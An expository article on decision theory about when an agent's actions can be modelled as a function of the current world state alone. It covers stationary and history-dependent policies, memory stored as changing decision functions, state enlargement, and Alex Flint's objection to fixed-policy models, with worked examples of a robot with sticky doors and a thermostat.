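# Agents whose actions depend on more than the current world state: internal state, randomness and outside oracles

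## The assumption that actions depend only on the world state

In computer science, economics and control engineering, an agent is broadly anything that acts in an environment. *Agents and Environments*, a section of the online textbook at artint.info, lists a person, a dog, a worm, a lamp and a corporation as examples. A model of an agent has to specify how its actions are determined. The simplest assumption, and a very common one, is that the action is a function of the current world state, so the agent always acts the same way in the same state.

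Taken literally, this assumption excludes agents that act on memories, coin tosses or outside advice. Such an agent can act differently on two occasions when the world state is the same, unless the modeller defines the world state to include the memory, the coin or the adviser. Much of the theory of sequential decisions still makes the assumption, as do some theorems about coherent choice, and it usually causes no problems. There are good mathematical reasons for this, but they hold only under certain conditions.

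### A robot, three rooms and two sticky doors

Suppose a robot is always in exactly one of three rooms in a row: a left room, a hall and a right room. The agent is the robot's controller, so the position of the robot's body counts as part of the world. The *world state* at time $t$, written $s_t$, is the model's description of the world outside the agent at that moment. Here it is just the robot's room. At each time step, the controller issues an *action*, $a_t$, which is one of three commands: left, right or wait.

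The *transition rule* gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action. The action "left" takes the robot from the hall into the left room half of the time. Otherwise the door sticks and the robot stays in the hall. The right door sticks only a quarter of the time. Each attempt is independent of the earlier ones. Going back to the hall always works. An *observation* is the information the sensors provide about the state, which might be the room itself or only whether the robot is in the hall or in a side room. A *policy* is the agent's whole rule for picking actions over time.

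Sargent and Stachurski (2024), in *Dynamic Programming*, describe the standard loop: the controller observes the state, chooses an action and receives a reward that depends on both, and then the state updates. They define the state as a list of the variables "deemed relevant to choosing the current action". An agent's actions can still depend on something outside the state, even though this definition can make the assumption look true by definition. A variable can be irrelevant to choosing *well* and still affect what a particular agent does. For example, a superstitious robot might avoid whichever door stuck last, for no good reason. Its last failure would then affect its behaviour, even though the state doesn't need to include that failure for the robot to choose well.

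In symbols the assumption is

$$a_t = f(s_t),$$

with one function $f$ for all times. Ogawara (1964), in *A Note on Discrete Markovian Decision Processes*, calls a map from states to actions a *decision function*, and treats a policy as a sequence of them. The assumption is that the sequence repeats a single function forever. It is easy to refute for a given agent: two visits to the hall with two different commands are enough.

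This claim is distinct from some similar ones. Suppose the robot tries the left door on even clock ticks and the right door on odd ones. Then $a_t = f_t(s_t)$, where the function $f_t$ varies with the clock, so the state of the room alone no longer determines the action. If the robot instead tosses a coin whenever it is in the hall, the state fixes only the probabilities of its actions, written $\pi(a \mid s_t)$, and the robot can act differently on two identical visits.

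Observation is a little more awkward. If the sensor reading is itself a function of the state, $o_t = g(s_t)$, and the agent acts on the reading alone, then $a_t = f(g(s_t))$ is still a function of the state. In fact it is a more restricted one, because a robot that cannot tell the two side rooms apart must issue the same command in both. If the sensor is noisy, the state again fixes only probabilities. (What memory does for an agent that sees only part of the state is a large subject of its own.)

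Policies fall into three classes according to what they may depend on. The last column gives the number of deterministic policies the robot has for its first two decisions.

| Policy | Action at time $t$ | Deterministic versions, two decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Current-state | $f(s_t)$ | $3^3 = 27$ |
| Time-dependent | $f_t(s_t)$ | $27^2 = 729$ |
| History-dependent | $f_t(s_0, a_0, s_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, s_t)$ | $3^{30}$, about 200 trillion |

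The last figure counts every sequence of room, command and room, including those that the floor plan rules out. Each class contains the one above it, and each also has a randomised version, in which the function returns probabilities. Terminology varies in the literature. A current-state policy is usually called "stationary" or "stationary Markov", and a time-dependent one "Markov". Derman and Strauch (1966), in *A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes*, call the time-dependent kind "memoryless", although it has to keep track of time.

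### A Markov world can contain an agent with memory

The word "Markov" invites a confusion. The Markov property of the world is

$$P(s_{t+1} \mid s_0, a_0, \ldots, s_t, a_t) = P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Given the present state and action, what happens next doesn't depend on earlier events. The sticky doors satisfy this because each push succeeds or fails independently of earlier pushes. If a jammed door stayed jammed, they would not, because a robot in the hall whose last push on the left door failed would face different odds from one that had just arrived. Adding "left door jammed" and "right door jammed" to the state would restore the property.

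The Markov property restricts how the next state depends on the past once the action is given, but not how the agent chooses that action. Derman and Strauch take the property as their fundamental assumption, then define a decision rule as any function of the full record of past states and decisions. For example, suppose a robot starts in a hall, tosses a fair coin to pick a door, and tries the other door if the first one sticks. The doors still satisfy the Markov property, but the robot doesn't, because its command in the hall depends on what it did last.

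With such a policy, even the sequence of rooms is no longer a Markov chain. From the same room, the robot will be in the right room at the next tick with probability 3/4 if the left door has just stuck, but with probability zero if the right door has just stuck.

### Why the assumption usually costs nothing

So agents with memory are perfectly possible in a Markov world. The surprise is how little their memory buys them there. Derman and Strauch proved that for any history-dependent policy and any starting state there is a time-dependent policy, possibly randomised, with the same probability of each state-action pair at each time. Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, give the construction in one line. Write $d_t^{\pi}(s,a)$ for the probability that policy $\pi$ has the agent in state $s$ choosing action $a$ at time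 $t$, and $d_t^{\pi}(s)$ for the probability that it is in state $s$ at all. The replacement policy is

$$\pi'_t(a \mid s) = \frac{d_t^{\pi}(s,a)}{d_t^{\pi}(s)}.$$

In words: of all the runs in which the original agent is in room $s$ at time $t$, take the fraction in which it chooses $a$, and let the new agent choose $a$ with that probability. (Where the original agent is never in $s$ at time $t$, any choice will do.)

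The proof is by induction. Both agents start in the same state and pick their first action with the same probabilities. If the state-action probabilities agree at time $t$, the state probabilities agree at $t+1$, because by the Markov property the transition probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Multiplying by the fraction above then gives matching state-action probabilities at $t+1$, which completes the induction.

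The robot that switches doors tries each door with probability 1/2 at time 0. At time 1 it is in the left room with probability 1/4, in the right room with probability 3/8, and still in the hall with probability 3/8 (1/4 from a stuck left door and 1/8 from a stuck right door). Since it then tries the other door, it is in the hall commanding "right" with probability 1/4 and in the hall commanding "left" with probability 1/8. The replacement robot, if it is in the hall at time 1, therefore commands "right" with probability (1/4)/(3/8) = 2/3 and "left" with probability 1/3. Its probabilities of being in the hall and giving each command are then 3/8 × 2/3 = 1/4 and 3/8 × 1/3 = 1/8, which match the original robot's. If both robots also leave the side rooms at time 1, then at time 2 each is in the hall with probability 3/4, in the right room with probability 3/16, and in the left room with probability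 1/16.

The construction loses the connection between what happens at different times. The original robot never pushes twice in a row on a door that has stuck, but the replacement does so with probability 1/4 × 1/3 + 1/8 × 2/3 = 1/6. Observing a single tick across many runs would not distinguish the two robots, but observing whole runs would. Mutti and colleagues show this limit in general form. Time-dependent policies can match any policy's distribution of states, but not necessarily its distribution of whole trajectories.

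For a standard decision problem the loss is harmless. Let $r(s,a)$ be the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and let a discount factor $\beta$, at least 0 and below 1, shrink later rewards. The expected total is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \beta^t \sum_{s,a} d_t^{\pi}(s,a)\, r(s,a).$$

Only the single-time probabilities appear in it, so the replacement policy earns exactly as much as the original. Blackwell reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in a 1964 abstract, reproduced in Celebratio Mathematica, an online archive of mathematicians' work. Someone sees a pair $(x, y)$, picks an action $a$, and receives an income that depends only on $y$ and $a$. Blackwell showed that if the pair comes from a known distribution, the person gains nothing by letting the choice depend on $x$. In a decision process, $x$ corresponds to the past and $y$ to the present state.

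That removes the need for history, but actions may still depend on randomness and time. Randomness is easy to remove because the value of a random choice is a weighted average of the values of the possible actions, and the best of those actions is worth at least the average. Working backwards in time, one can therefore replace each random choice with its best action without lowering the value.

To show that an optimal policy need not depend on the time step, Ogawara builds an argument from earlier theorems of Blackwell's. Let $(d_1, d_2, d_3, \ldots)$ be an optimal sequence of decision functions. Because it is optimal, it is at least as good as its own tail $(d_2, d_3, \ldots)$. Adding a step of $d_1$ to the front of both preserves the comparison, so $(d_1, d_1, d_2, \ldots)$ is at least as good as the original sequence. Repeating this lengthens the opening block of $d_1$, and discounting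 multiplies everything after a block of $n$ steps by $\beta^n$, which goes to zero. In the limit, using $d_1$ forever is at least as good as the optimal sequence.

*Discrete Dynamic Programming* (Blackwell, 1962) studies problems with finitely many states and actions and discounted income. The classical result for this setting is that some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal from every starting state. The robot has infinitely many history-dependent policies over an endless run, but a search for an optimal policy needs to check only 27 candidates.

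Suppose the robot earns one point for each tick that it waits in the right room, with a discount factor of $\beta = 0.9$. The best decision function is "go right, and once there, wait". A robot in the hall can expect a discounted 8.71 points from then on, whether it has just arrived or has seen the door stick five times in a row. Its past failures give no information about the next attempt, so remembering them would not help.

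The theorem guarantees only that at least one optimal policy has the form $f(s_t)$. Other optimal policies may use memory without performing any better, and an agent that performs badly may have any structure. A designer can therefore consider only policies that depend on the current state, but an agent's capability doesn't show that it lacks memory.

### The conditions

The two results rest on a fairly long list of conditions, and it helps to have them in one place.

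- The state must have the Markov property, and the agent must see all of it. Doors that stay jammed break the former, a camera that cannot tell the side rooms apart breaks the latter.
- Whoever chooses the policy must know the transition rule and the rewards. If nobody knows how often the left door sticks, a record of past attempts is evidence about the next one.
- The transition rule and the rewards must not drift. Furukawa, in *A Markov Decision Process with Non-Stationary Transition Laws*, traces the neat results for the discounted case to this condition. Padakandla (2020), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments*, gives the example of a traffic light that acts on how full each lane is while the inflow of cars changes over the day; a single decision function may then fall short of the optimum. Derman and Strauch's replacement would survive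 a change on a known timetable, since it allows a different function at each tick. Ogawara's repetition argument would not.
- The horizon must be infinite and the discount factor below one. With a deadline, the right choice can depend on how much time is left, so the agent needs the clock. Without discounting, Ogawara notes, repeating the first function of an optimal policy may fail. Suppose only the long-run average counts. A robot that wastes one tick in the left room and then goes right for good is optimal, while repeating its first function keeps it in the left room forever. (Another current-state policy does fine here. It is the argument that breaks.)
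- States and actions must be finite in number, at least for the simple versions. With countably many states, according to *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation*, a strategy that stays near-optimal for all discount factors close to one may exist without being stationary.
- The goal must be the expected sum of rewards that each depend on one state and one action. Variance breaks this, since the variance of a total depends on how rewards at different times go together, and *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2011) accordingly considers policies on an enlarged state. So does a demand that every single run cover both side rooms.
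- The reward must be a single number, with no side constraints. Derman and Strauch point out that a linear goal with linear constraints on long-run frequencies can put the optimum outside the current-state class.
- For the replacement of history by chance, the agent needs a source of random draws.
- The world must respond to the action and not to the rule behind it. In Derman and Strauch's set-up the transition probabilities take the state and the decision as inputs and nothing else. An opponent who studies the robot's policy in order to block the door it will choose does not fit that description.

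When rewards have several components instead of one, an agent may need either memory or randomness to achieve some of the best expected returns. Mifrani (2023), in *A Counterexample and a Corrective to the Vector Extension*, gives an example with two states, two actions and three decisions. One policy beats another only if its expected return is at least as high in every component and higher in at least one. A policy that remembers earlier states can achieve an expected return of (30.0, −7.8), which no other such policy beats. Mifrani searched all 64 deterministic time-dependent policies without memory and found none with that return. But each component of the expected return depends only on the probabilities of states and actions at each time, so Derman and Strauch's construction gives a randomised policy that has the same return and needs no memory.

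## How a decision function that changes over time stores memory

A robot that tries the other door after a failed push has to store which door it tried last. One design gives its controller a register that holds "left" or "right". Another gives the controller only a table with one command for each room, which it rewrites after each push. The current table then shows which door the robot tried last, just as the register would.

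### From a changing function to a memory, and back

Let $S$ be the set of world states and $A$ the set of actions. At time $t$ the agent applies the decision function $f_t$, which maps $S$ to $A$, so its action is $a_t = f_t(s_t)$. An *update rule* $U$ then supplies the next function:

$$f_{t+1} = U(f_t, s_t, a_t).$$

The robot needs only two functions. Both return "wait" in the side rooms. In the hall, $f_L$ returns "left" and $f_R$ returns "right". The update rule switches to the other function after any push from the hall and otherwise keeps the current one. Suppose the robot uses $f_L$ at time 0 and the left door sticks. The robot commands "left" at time 0 and "right" at time 1, although it is in the hall both times.

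The rule $U$ looks at nothing older than the present step. The past gets in anyway, through $f_t$:

$$f_2 = U(U(f_0, s_0, a_0), s_1, a_1).$$

Given the starting function and the update rule, $f_t$ therefore depends on everything that happened before time $t$. Anyone who knows the current function can tell two pasts apart if those pasts lead to different functions. If they lead to the same function, the agent has permanently lost the difference between them, because it has no other record of the past to use in its next action or update.

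It is easy to rewrite such an agent as one with a fixed function and an explicit memory. Let the memory $m_t$ be the function $f_t$ itself, stored as a table. Define

$$g(s, m) = m(s), \qquad m_{t+1} = U(m_t, s_t, a_t).$$

The function $g$ looks up the present state in the stored table and returns the action listed there. Only the table changes, while $g$ and $U$ stay fixed. Similarly, a computer's fixed hardware runs a program stored in its memory. When somebody loads a new program, one can say either that the machine's behaviour rule changed or that the rule stayed the same and the data changed.

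The translation also runs the other way. A *Mealy machine* is a machine with internal states whose output and next internal state depend on its present internal state and its input. Write its output as $g(s, m)$ and its next internal state as $\delta(m, s)$. For each internal state $m$, define a decision function by holding $m$ fixed:

$$f_m(s) = g(s, m).$$

At time $t$ the machine applies $f_{m_t}$. Every change of internal state selects a member of this family, so an agent with memory is an agent whose decision function may change from step to step. (There is a catch when two internal states give the same function, which the alarm example below brings out.)

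The textbook at artint.info builds its controllers from two functions. "Remember" computes the next memory from the current memory and the latest percept, and "command" computes a command from the same two inputs. Its running example is a household agent that buys toilet paper. The agent orders four dozen rolls if it has fewer than five dozen in stock and the price is below 90% of the average over the last 20 days. Otherwise, it orders one dozen if it has fewer than a dozen, and nothing if it has more. If there are three dozen rolls in stock, the price is $1.90 and the stored average is $2.00, the threshold is $1.80 and the agent orders nothing. If the stored average is $2.20 instead, the threshold is $1.98 and the agent orders four dozen. Each value of the average gives a different function from price and stock to orders.

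In a simplified version, the agent stores only that one number and moves it a twentieth of the way towards each new price. The textbook's list of what a memory can hold also includes the *Q-function*, an estimate of how good each action is in each world state. If an agent revises these estimates as it learns and always takes the action with the highest estimate, its decision function and its memory are nearly the same object.

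### A thermostat that remembers one bit

The smallest useful case is a thermostat with *hysteresis*, meaning that its response to a mild temperature depends on earlier temperatures. It has three world states (cold, mild and warm) and two actions (heat and off). The thermostat heats when the room is cold, stops when it is warm, and continues its previous action when it is mild. This prevents it from switching the heater on and off every few seconds around a single threshold.

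Each of the three temperatures can map to either of two actions, so there are $2^3 = 8$ possible functions, and the thermostat uses two of them.

| Function in force | Cold | Mild | Warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_{\text{heat}}$ | heat | heat | off |
| $f_{\text{off}}$ | heat | off | off |

The update rule is $U(f, s, a) = f_a$, so the thermostat uses $f_{\text{heat}}$ after heating and $f_{\text{off}}$ after not heating. If the readings are cold, mild, warm, mild, cold, then the actions are heat, heat, off, off, heat. The two mild readings produce different actions, so no single function of temperature describes the thermostat.

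Having two possible functions stores one bit. After the first cold or warm reading, the bit records which of the two occurred most recently, but not how long ago or how many mild readings have followed.

If the heater's setting counts as part of the world, the world state becomes one of six pairs, such as (mild, heater on). One fixed function then covers every case. It turns the heater on if the room is cold, turns it off if the room is warm, and leaves it as it is if the room is mild. The action is again a function of the current world state, though nothing about the room or the heater has changed. The position of the heater's switch still stores the bit, but the modeller now counts the switch as part of the world instead of part of the agent.

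The two descriptions agree only if nothing but the thermostat moves the switch. Suppose the room is mild, the heater is off, and somebody turns it on by hand. A thermostat that reads the heater's setting will leave it on, but one with a private bit still holds "off" and will turn the heater off again. So a modeller who wants to treat an agent's memory as part of the world state should check that the agent reads it from there.

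The same question about the agent's boundary arises for AI systems. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents built from large language models as a learned core coupled to an engineered runtime, the surrounding software, through an interface that keeps control state outside the core. This control state is part of the world the agent reads if "the agent" means only the core, but it is internal state if "the agent" includes the runtime. A claim that such a system has or lacks memory is therefore incomplete without a definition of the agent.

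### How much the current function can reveal

With finitely many states and actions, there are $|A|^{|S|}$ functions from $S$ to $A$. Learning which one is in force therefore gives at most

$$\log_2 |A|^{|S|} = |S| \log_2 |A| \text{ bits}.$$

The bound is 3 bits for the thermostat, which uses one of them, and about 4.75 bits for the robot, which has three rooms and three commands. If the agent updates its function by $U$ alone, the function is its entire memory, so the bound limits everything it can retain. For the thermostat, two temperature readings can come in $3 \times 3 = 9$ combinations, but only eight functions exist, so at least two of these combinations must lead to the same function.

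Reading all of those bits takes more than watching. A single action shows only the value of the function at the state that happened to come up. To read the whole function, an examiner would need three copies of the thermostat, frozen at the same moment, to try one in each temperature. (If the functions return probabilities, there are infinitely many of them and the bound no longer applies, but the examiner then needs many trials to estimate each probability.)

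The bound is enormous for an agent that distinguishes many states. Sargent and Stachurski describe a bookseller who keeps between 0 and 10 copies of each of 100 titles, which gives $11^{100}$ possible inventories, far more than the number of atoms in the known universe. A function that assigns either "order" or "don't order" to each inventory could in principle hold $11^{100}$ bits. Most of these bits would concern inventories that never occur. The agent can use them to store information without affecting its actions, because they only determine what it would do in situations it never meets.

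An agent can still remember more than its current function shows. For example, an agent might face two world states, quiet and alarm, and have two actions, wait and act. It ignores two alarms, acts on the third, and then starts counting again.

| Alarms ignored so far | Quiet | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | wait | wait |
| 1 | wait | wait |
| 2 | wait | act |

The memory can take three values, but the first two rows contain the same function. An examiner who knows the current function can therefore tell only whether the next alarm will trigger the agent.

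The translation from Mealy machines can fail if the update uses only the current function, state and action, because two memory states can share the same function. For example, an agent might ignore the first two alarms and act on the third. At each of the first two alarms, the function is "always wait", the state is "alarm" and the action is "wait". After the first alarm, the next function is again "always wait", but after the second, it is the one that acts on an alarm. No rule $U(f_t, s_t, a_t)$ can return both functions from the same inputs. The family $f_m$ still describes the agent correctly at each moment, but the update has to use the label $m$, not just the function.

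Decision functions that change by $U$ therefore correspond exactly to Mealy machines in which no two internal states share a decision function. In every other Mealy machine, some memory stays hidden for at least one step. Such a machine can have arbitrarily more memory than its current decision function can store. For example, an agent that acts on every thousandth alarm has a thousand memory values, or about 10 bits, but uses only two decision functions. With two world states and two actions, a decision function can store at most 2 bits.

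The hidden part does show up later. If an examiner sounds two alarms in a row, an agent that has ignored none so far will wait twice, while one that has ignored one will wait and then act. What separates the two is their *residual behaviour*, the complete rule for future actions that remains after a given history. (How many internal states a given behaviour needs at the least is a question about residual behaviours.)

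### What drives the change decides what it records

A decision function can change without recording anything about the agent's past. *Designer's Approach*, a set of notes on control problems, considers a decision maker who has no access to past observations or actions and applies $A_t = \pi_t(Y_t)$, where $Y_t$ is the current observation. The strategy is a list $\pi_1, \ldots, \pi_T$ with a function for each time step. Someone who knows that $\pi_7$ is in use learns only that it is time 7, whatever the decision maker has seen. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, a post about when behaviour can count as pursuing a goal, the action may also depend on the time and the current state, and according to a footnote the agent has no memory beyond the state.

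In these time-dependent policies, the clock drives the change, so the function stores at most the time. It may store less, as with the robot that tries the left door on even ticks and the right door on odd ticks, whose function shows only whether the tick is even. The agent needs access to a clock, and if the clock is inside the agent, it is internal state. The textbook at artint.info gives the example of an agent that follows a fixed list of instructions and remembers its place in the list.

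Where the agent's own history drives the change, as in the thermostat, the function stores something about that history.

It is also possible for the change to come from outside. Suppose a householder reads a forecast of frost and reprograms the thermostat to heat in mild weather too. The function in force now carries information about the forecast, which the thermostat never sensed, and about the householder's wishes. In symbols,

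$$f_{t+1} = U(f_t, s_t, a_t, x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is whatever the outsider puts in. A modeller can count $x_t$ among the agent's inputs, in which case the reprogramming becomes one more event in its history. But a record of temperatures and actions alone will not explain why the thermostat changed.

An examiner can separate these cases by running the same agent repeatedly from the same start. If its functions at a given tick differ between runs with different inputs, the clock alone can't explain the difference. If they differ between runs with identical inputs, the cause is either chance or something outside the record. Real agents' functions often change for several of these reasons. A heating controller may follow a weekly timetable, retain the last extreme temperature and accept new settings from its owner, so its current function combines all three kinds of information.

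### Putting the memory into the state

Treating the heater's setting as part of the world is an instance of a general move. *State enlargement* redefines the world state to include whatever else the action depends on. For a Mealy machine the enlarged state is the pair $(s_t, m_t)$, and the action is $g(s_t, m_t)$, one fixed function of it. If the original world had the Markov property, the enlarged one has it too:

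$$P(s', m' \mid s, m, a) = \begin{cases} P(s' \mid s, a) & \text{if } m' = \delta(m, s), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The world part of the state changes as it did before, and the memory part follows its update rule. In the same way, we can add the time to the state to account for a clock, and in principle we can add a random seed.

Robot planners use a version of this when the robot cannot see where it is. They replace the history of readings and commands with a probability distribution over positions, which they revise at each step. *Probabilistic Information Spaces* says that the set of all such distributions "can be treated as just another state space", and that the planner can then work in that space without keeping histories.

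The first drawback of this enlargement is size, because it multiplies the number of world states by the number of memory values. If the robot remembers the last ten rooms as well as its present one, it goes from 3 states to $3^{11} = 177{,}147$. If the bookseller remembers yesterday's inventory as well as today's, the $11^{100}$ states become $11^{200}$. If the memory is a probability distribution, the space is infinite even for a world with two states, since a belief can be any number between 0 and 1. *The Bayesian Agent* points out that if an agent keeps its whole history, the number of its possible states grows exponentially with time, and even specifying an action for each one becomes hard. In that paper, the agent instead compresses its history by computing each new memory from the previous memory and the new observation, and it permanently loses whatever it leaves out.

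The number of policies grows even faster. With the bit included, the thermostat has six enlarged states, so if the update rule is given, there are $2^6 = 64$ functions instead of 8. If the designer can also choose what the thermostat writes into its memory, each action becomes a pair (heat or off, write 0 or write 1), and there are $4^6 = 4096$ functions.

Another drawback is that an observer may not see all of the enlarged state. Someone who logs the temperature of the room but cannot open the thermostat sees the same reading followed by different actions. The action is a function of the enlarged state, but the observer can't use this to predict anything until they infer the bit. The standard theorems also require the state to be known. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the usual model of a Markov decision process as one in which the environment defines the states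 and the agent observes them directly at each step. Memory doesn't fit this description neatly, because the agent's designer defines it and the agent may be unable to inspect all of it, as when a person has formed a habit without noticing.

Enlarging the state can also make the assumption empty. Let the state be the complete history, $h_t = (s_0, a_0, s_1, \ldots, s_t)$. Any deterministic agent without outside interference now acts as a function of its state, however strange its behaviour. In the three-rooms example, the test was to find two visits to the hall with different commands. That test can't find a violation here, because the history grows at every tick and so no run visits the same state twice. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, is defined this way. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes each of its actions as a function of all the earlier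 actions, observations and rewards. This is a good definition of an agent, but it rules out almost nothing about how an agent may use its past.

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* makes a closely parallel point about rewards. If we can choose the reward at every time step freely, any policy is optimal for some non-trivial rewards, because we can reward whatever the policy does. To get a substantive result, the post assigns values only to final states, and shows that some policies are then optimal only if every final state has the same value. Similarly, the claim that an agent acts on the current state has content if the modeller first decides what belongs to the state on independent grounds, such as what affects the next reading or the reward, and only then looks at the agent. The claim can't fail if the modeller keeps adding variables until it is true.

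### Internal states in Cartesian world models

Some models instead keep the memory explicitly inside the agent. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a website for research on AI alignment), draws a sharp boundary between the agent, which has internal states $i$, and the environment, which has states $e$. Observations $o$ and actions $a$ cross this boundary. Four maps connect these variables. "Observe" gives what the agent perceives, "orient" gives its internal state, "decide" turns the internal state into an action, and "execute" gives the effect on the environment.

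Whether these internal states amount to memory depends on the inputs of "orient". If it took only the latest observation, the action would be $\text{decide}(\text{orient}(o))$, and the agent would retain nothing. The post is not quite consistent about these inputs. Its verbal definition says "orient" describes "internal state probabilities given observations" and leaves out any earlier internal state. A reader asks in the comments whether a nearby sentence about humans was meant to say that one observation can lead to different internal states, depending on the previous internal state.

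The formal definition does include the previous internal state. After the action, the environment moves to a new state, the agent receives $o$, and its next internal state $i'$ is drawn from $\text{orient}(o, i)$. The post's use of the model also requires the previous internal state. To represent an agent that cannot see the whole world state, the post treats internal states as probability distributions over world states and uses "orient" to revise them by Bayes' rule, and revising a belief requires the old one. (The revision usually also requires the last action, which the agent can recover here because it was $\text{decide}(i)$.) So these internal states are memory in the full sense, and the verbal definition is best read as an abbreviation of the formal one.

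The thermostat in the post has no hysteresis, because each observation corresponds to exactly one internal state. Adding hysteresis takes two internal states, $i_{\text{heat}}$ and $i_{\text{off}}$, and this rule:

$$\text{orient}(\text{cold}, i) = i_{\text{heat}}, \quad \text{orient}(\text{warm}, i) = i_{\text{off}}, \quad \text{orient}(\text{mild}, i) = i.$$

"Decide" chooses heating in $i_{\text{heat}}$ and no heating in $i_{\text{off}}$. The mild reading can now lead to either internal state, but only because the previous internal state is also an input.

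In a Mealy machine, the observation acts directly on the output, so the function from temperatures to actions changes as the memory changes. A Cartesian world model produces the same behaviour, but the observation affects the action only through the internal state. The agent seen from outside seems to have a changing decision function, while in the model "decide" is a fixed function applied to a changing internal state.

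The post also considers agents that choose the entire "decide" function instead of one action at a time. With two internal states and two actions, such an agent has four functions to choose from, but it chooses only one for the whole run. By the translation above, this restriction excludes no behaviour, provided there are enough internal states to hold whatever would otherwise change. The post describes the boundary as part of the model, not of reality, and raises the concern that an agent could discover this and begin to treat becoming a different type of agent as one of its available actions.

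### Flint's objection to fixed policies

Alex Flint, an independent researcher, thinks this kind of model does real damage. He uses the term "fixed policy assumption" for the assumption that the environment changes over time while the agent's policy stays the same. He grants that it often works. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner runs the same program every time its owner switches it on, even though charges are moving around in its circuits. But he complains that people who are used to the assumption stop noticing it, and he works through twelve ways this can go wrong.

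A model that treats a decision function as fixed can't represent anything that writes to it, and this can lead to mistakes. Someone who thinks of their own decision-making as a fixed procedure will expect to file their tax return next week as readily as today, but they may forget, and each postponement also strengthens the habit of postponing. An AI system that infers a person's values from their behaviour and assumes those values are fixed would do badly with a child, whose values are still changing. An AI system planning an upgrade to its own hardware may fail to foresee that the upgrade will change how it makes decisions.

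Flint considers letting some actions and observations modify the policy. He argues that if they can modify any aspect of it, "all the way to the bottom", much of the existing theory fails. He names the basic theorems of *reinforcement learning* (learning a policy from rewards) and *inverse reinforcement learning* (inferring what an agent values from what it does), older planning and control algorithms, and the conclusions economists draw from the rational-actor model.

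If the decision function changes by any law, so that the next function depends in a fixed way on the present function, the state and the action, then the pair $(s_t, f_t)$ is an enlarged state on which the agent follows one fixed rule. This weakens Flint's distinction between policies that behave differently at different times and policies that themselves change, such as a neural network whose coefficients vary from one step to the next. He says that classical reinforcement learning considers the first kind but not the second. The two kinds don't differ in behaviour, because a network with a fixed rule for varying its coefficients is a fixed policy with a large memory.

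The classical theorem that some deterministic current-state policy is optimal also still holds. It concerns which policies do best in a given problem, and it doesn't assume that the agent has a fixed policy. A decision function that evolves by $U$ is a history-dependent policy, so it is already covered by the theorem's comparison with stationary policies. Even if the robot with the sticky doors rewrites its table after every push, it can't expect more than 8.71 points from the hall. Flint's statement is too strong if it is read as a claim about this theorem and about ordinary lawful change.

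The theorem assumes that the agent will keep carrying out whatever policy is chosen. Suppose a magnet in the right room scrambles the controller's table. "Go right, and once there, wait" is still a well-defined policy, but the robot can no longer execute it, because the scrambled table issues the commands once the robot enters the room. The three-room model is now wrong, but one can repair it by adding "intact" or "scrambled" to the state and treating a scrambled controller's commands as part of the transition rule, like the sticking of the doors. The theorem then applies to the larger problem, and the optimal policy specifies whether an intact controller should enter the right room.

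Memory is a bigger problem for inverse reinforcement learning, because the observer can't see it. Suppose an observer tries to infer a thermostat's goal from a log of temperatures and actions. If they assume that the action is a fixed function of temperature, the log contradicts this. If they allow one hidden bit with a simple update rule, the log fits and they can predict the next action. But if they allow a new function at every step with no restriction, every log fits equally well and they can't predict anything. Flint makes the same point about values that may vary arbitrarily over time, though he concedes that the method might work if there were limits on how fast they vary. So knowing that some fixed rule on a larger state exists doesn't help the observer unless they also know something about that rule.

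The phrase "all the way to the bottom" still needs examination. The repair for the magnet worked because an intact controller still had a choice to make. Suppose that events can alter the update rule $U$ too. The modeller can put $U$ into the state, but then something else has to govern how $U$ changes, and events may be able to alter that as well. Each enlargement moves another part of the agent into the state and leaves less of it outside to do the choosing. When the whole controller is in the state, the laws of physics take each enlarged state to the next, perhaps with some chance involved. The enlargement reply is right that there is a fixed rule at the bottom, but that rule is not a policy. An optimal policy picks the best available action in each state, and in this model the state already settles the action, so there are no alternatives to maximise over.

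Flint has a point here, although it concerns choice more than change. Demski and Garrabrant, whose work he cites as an inspiration, illustrate it with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, and can treat himself as an "unchanging indivisible atom" because he is outside the game. Emmy is part of the environment she is trying to influence and is made of the same kind of stuff, so her decision is itself a fact about that environment. Since she will take only one action, it is unclear what it means for that action to be better than the others. Demski and Garrabrant say that one of the major open problems in decision theory is how an agent should reason about what would happen if it took one action when it can prove that it will take another.

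## How much internal state a behaviour requires

An observer who logs a thermostat's readings and actions can't see its hidden bit, but can infer that the bit exists because the thermostat acts differently at the same mild temperature. A deterministic agent's complete behaviour fixes the minimum number of internal states it could have, but not how it stores them or whether it has unnecessary ones.

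### Residual behaviours as states

Suppose an agent receives one input per tick from a finite set $S$ and responds with an action from a finite set $A$. Its behaviour is a function $\beta$ from non-empty strings of inputs to actions, where $\beta(s_0 s_1 \ldots s_t)$ is the action at time $t$. (Past actions don't need a separate entry, because the past inputs determine them.) After a string of inputs $w$, the agent's residual behaviour is

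$$\beta_w(v) = \beta(wv) \quad \text{for every non-empty string } v.$$

Two histories have the same residual behaviour if no future inputs would ever bring out a difference between them.

The smallest Mealy machine with behaviour $\beta$ has one internal state for each distinct residual behaviour of $\beta$. If there are infinitely many, no finite machine has that behaviour. This is the input-output version of the Myhill-Nerode theorem, which covers automata that only accept or reject strings. *An introduction to finite automata and their connection to logic* (2010) presents the classical version, in which two strings are equivalent if, whenever the same continuation is added to both, the results are either both accepted or both rejected.

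No machine can have fewer states. Suppose the histories $w$ and $w'$ leave a machine in the same internal state. What it does from then on depends only on that state and later inputs, so $\beta_w = \beta_{w'}$. Histories with different residual behaviours must therefore lead to different states.

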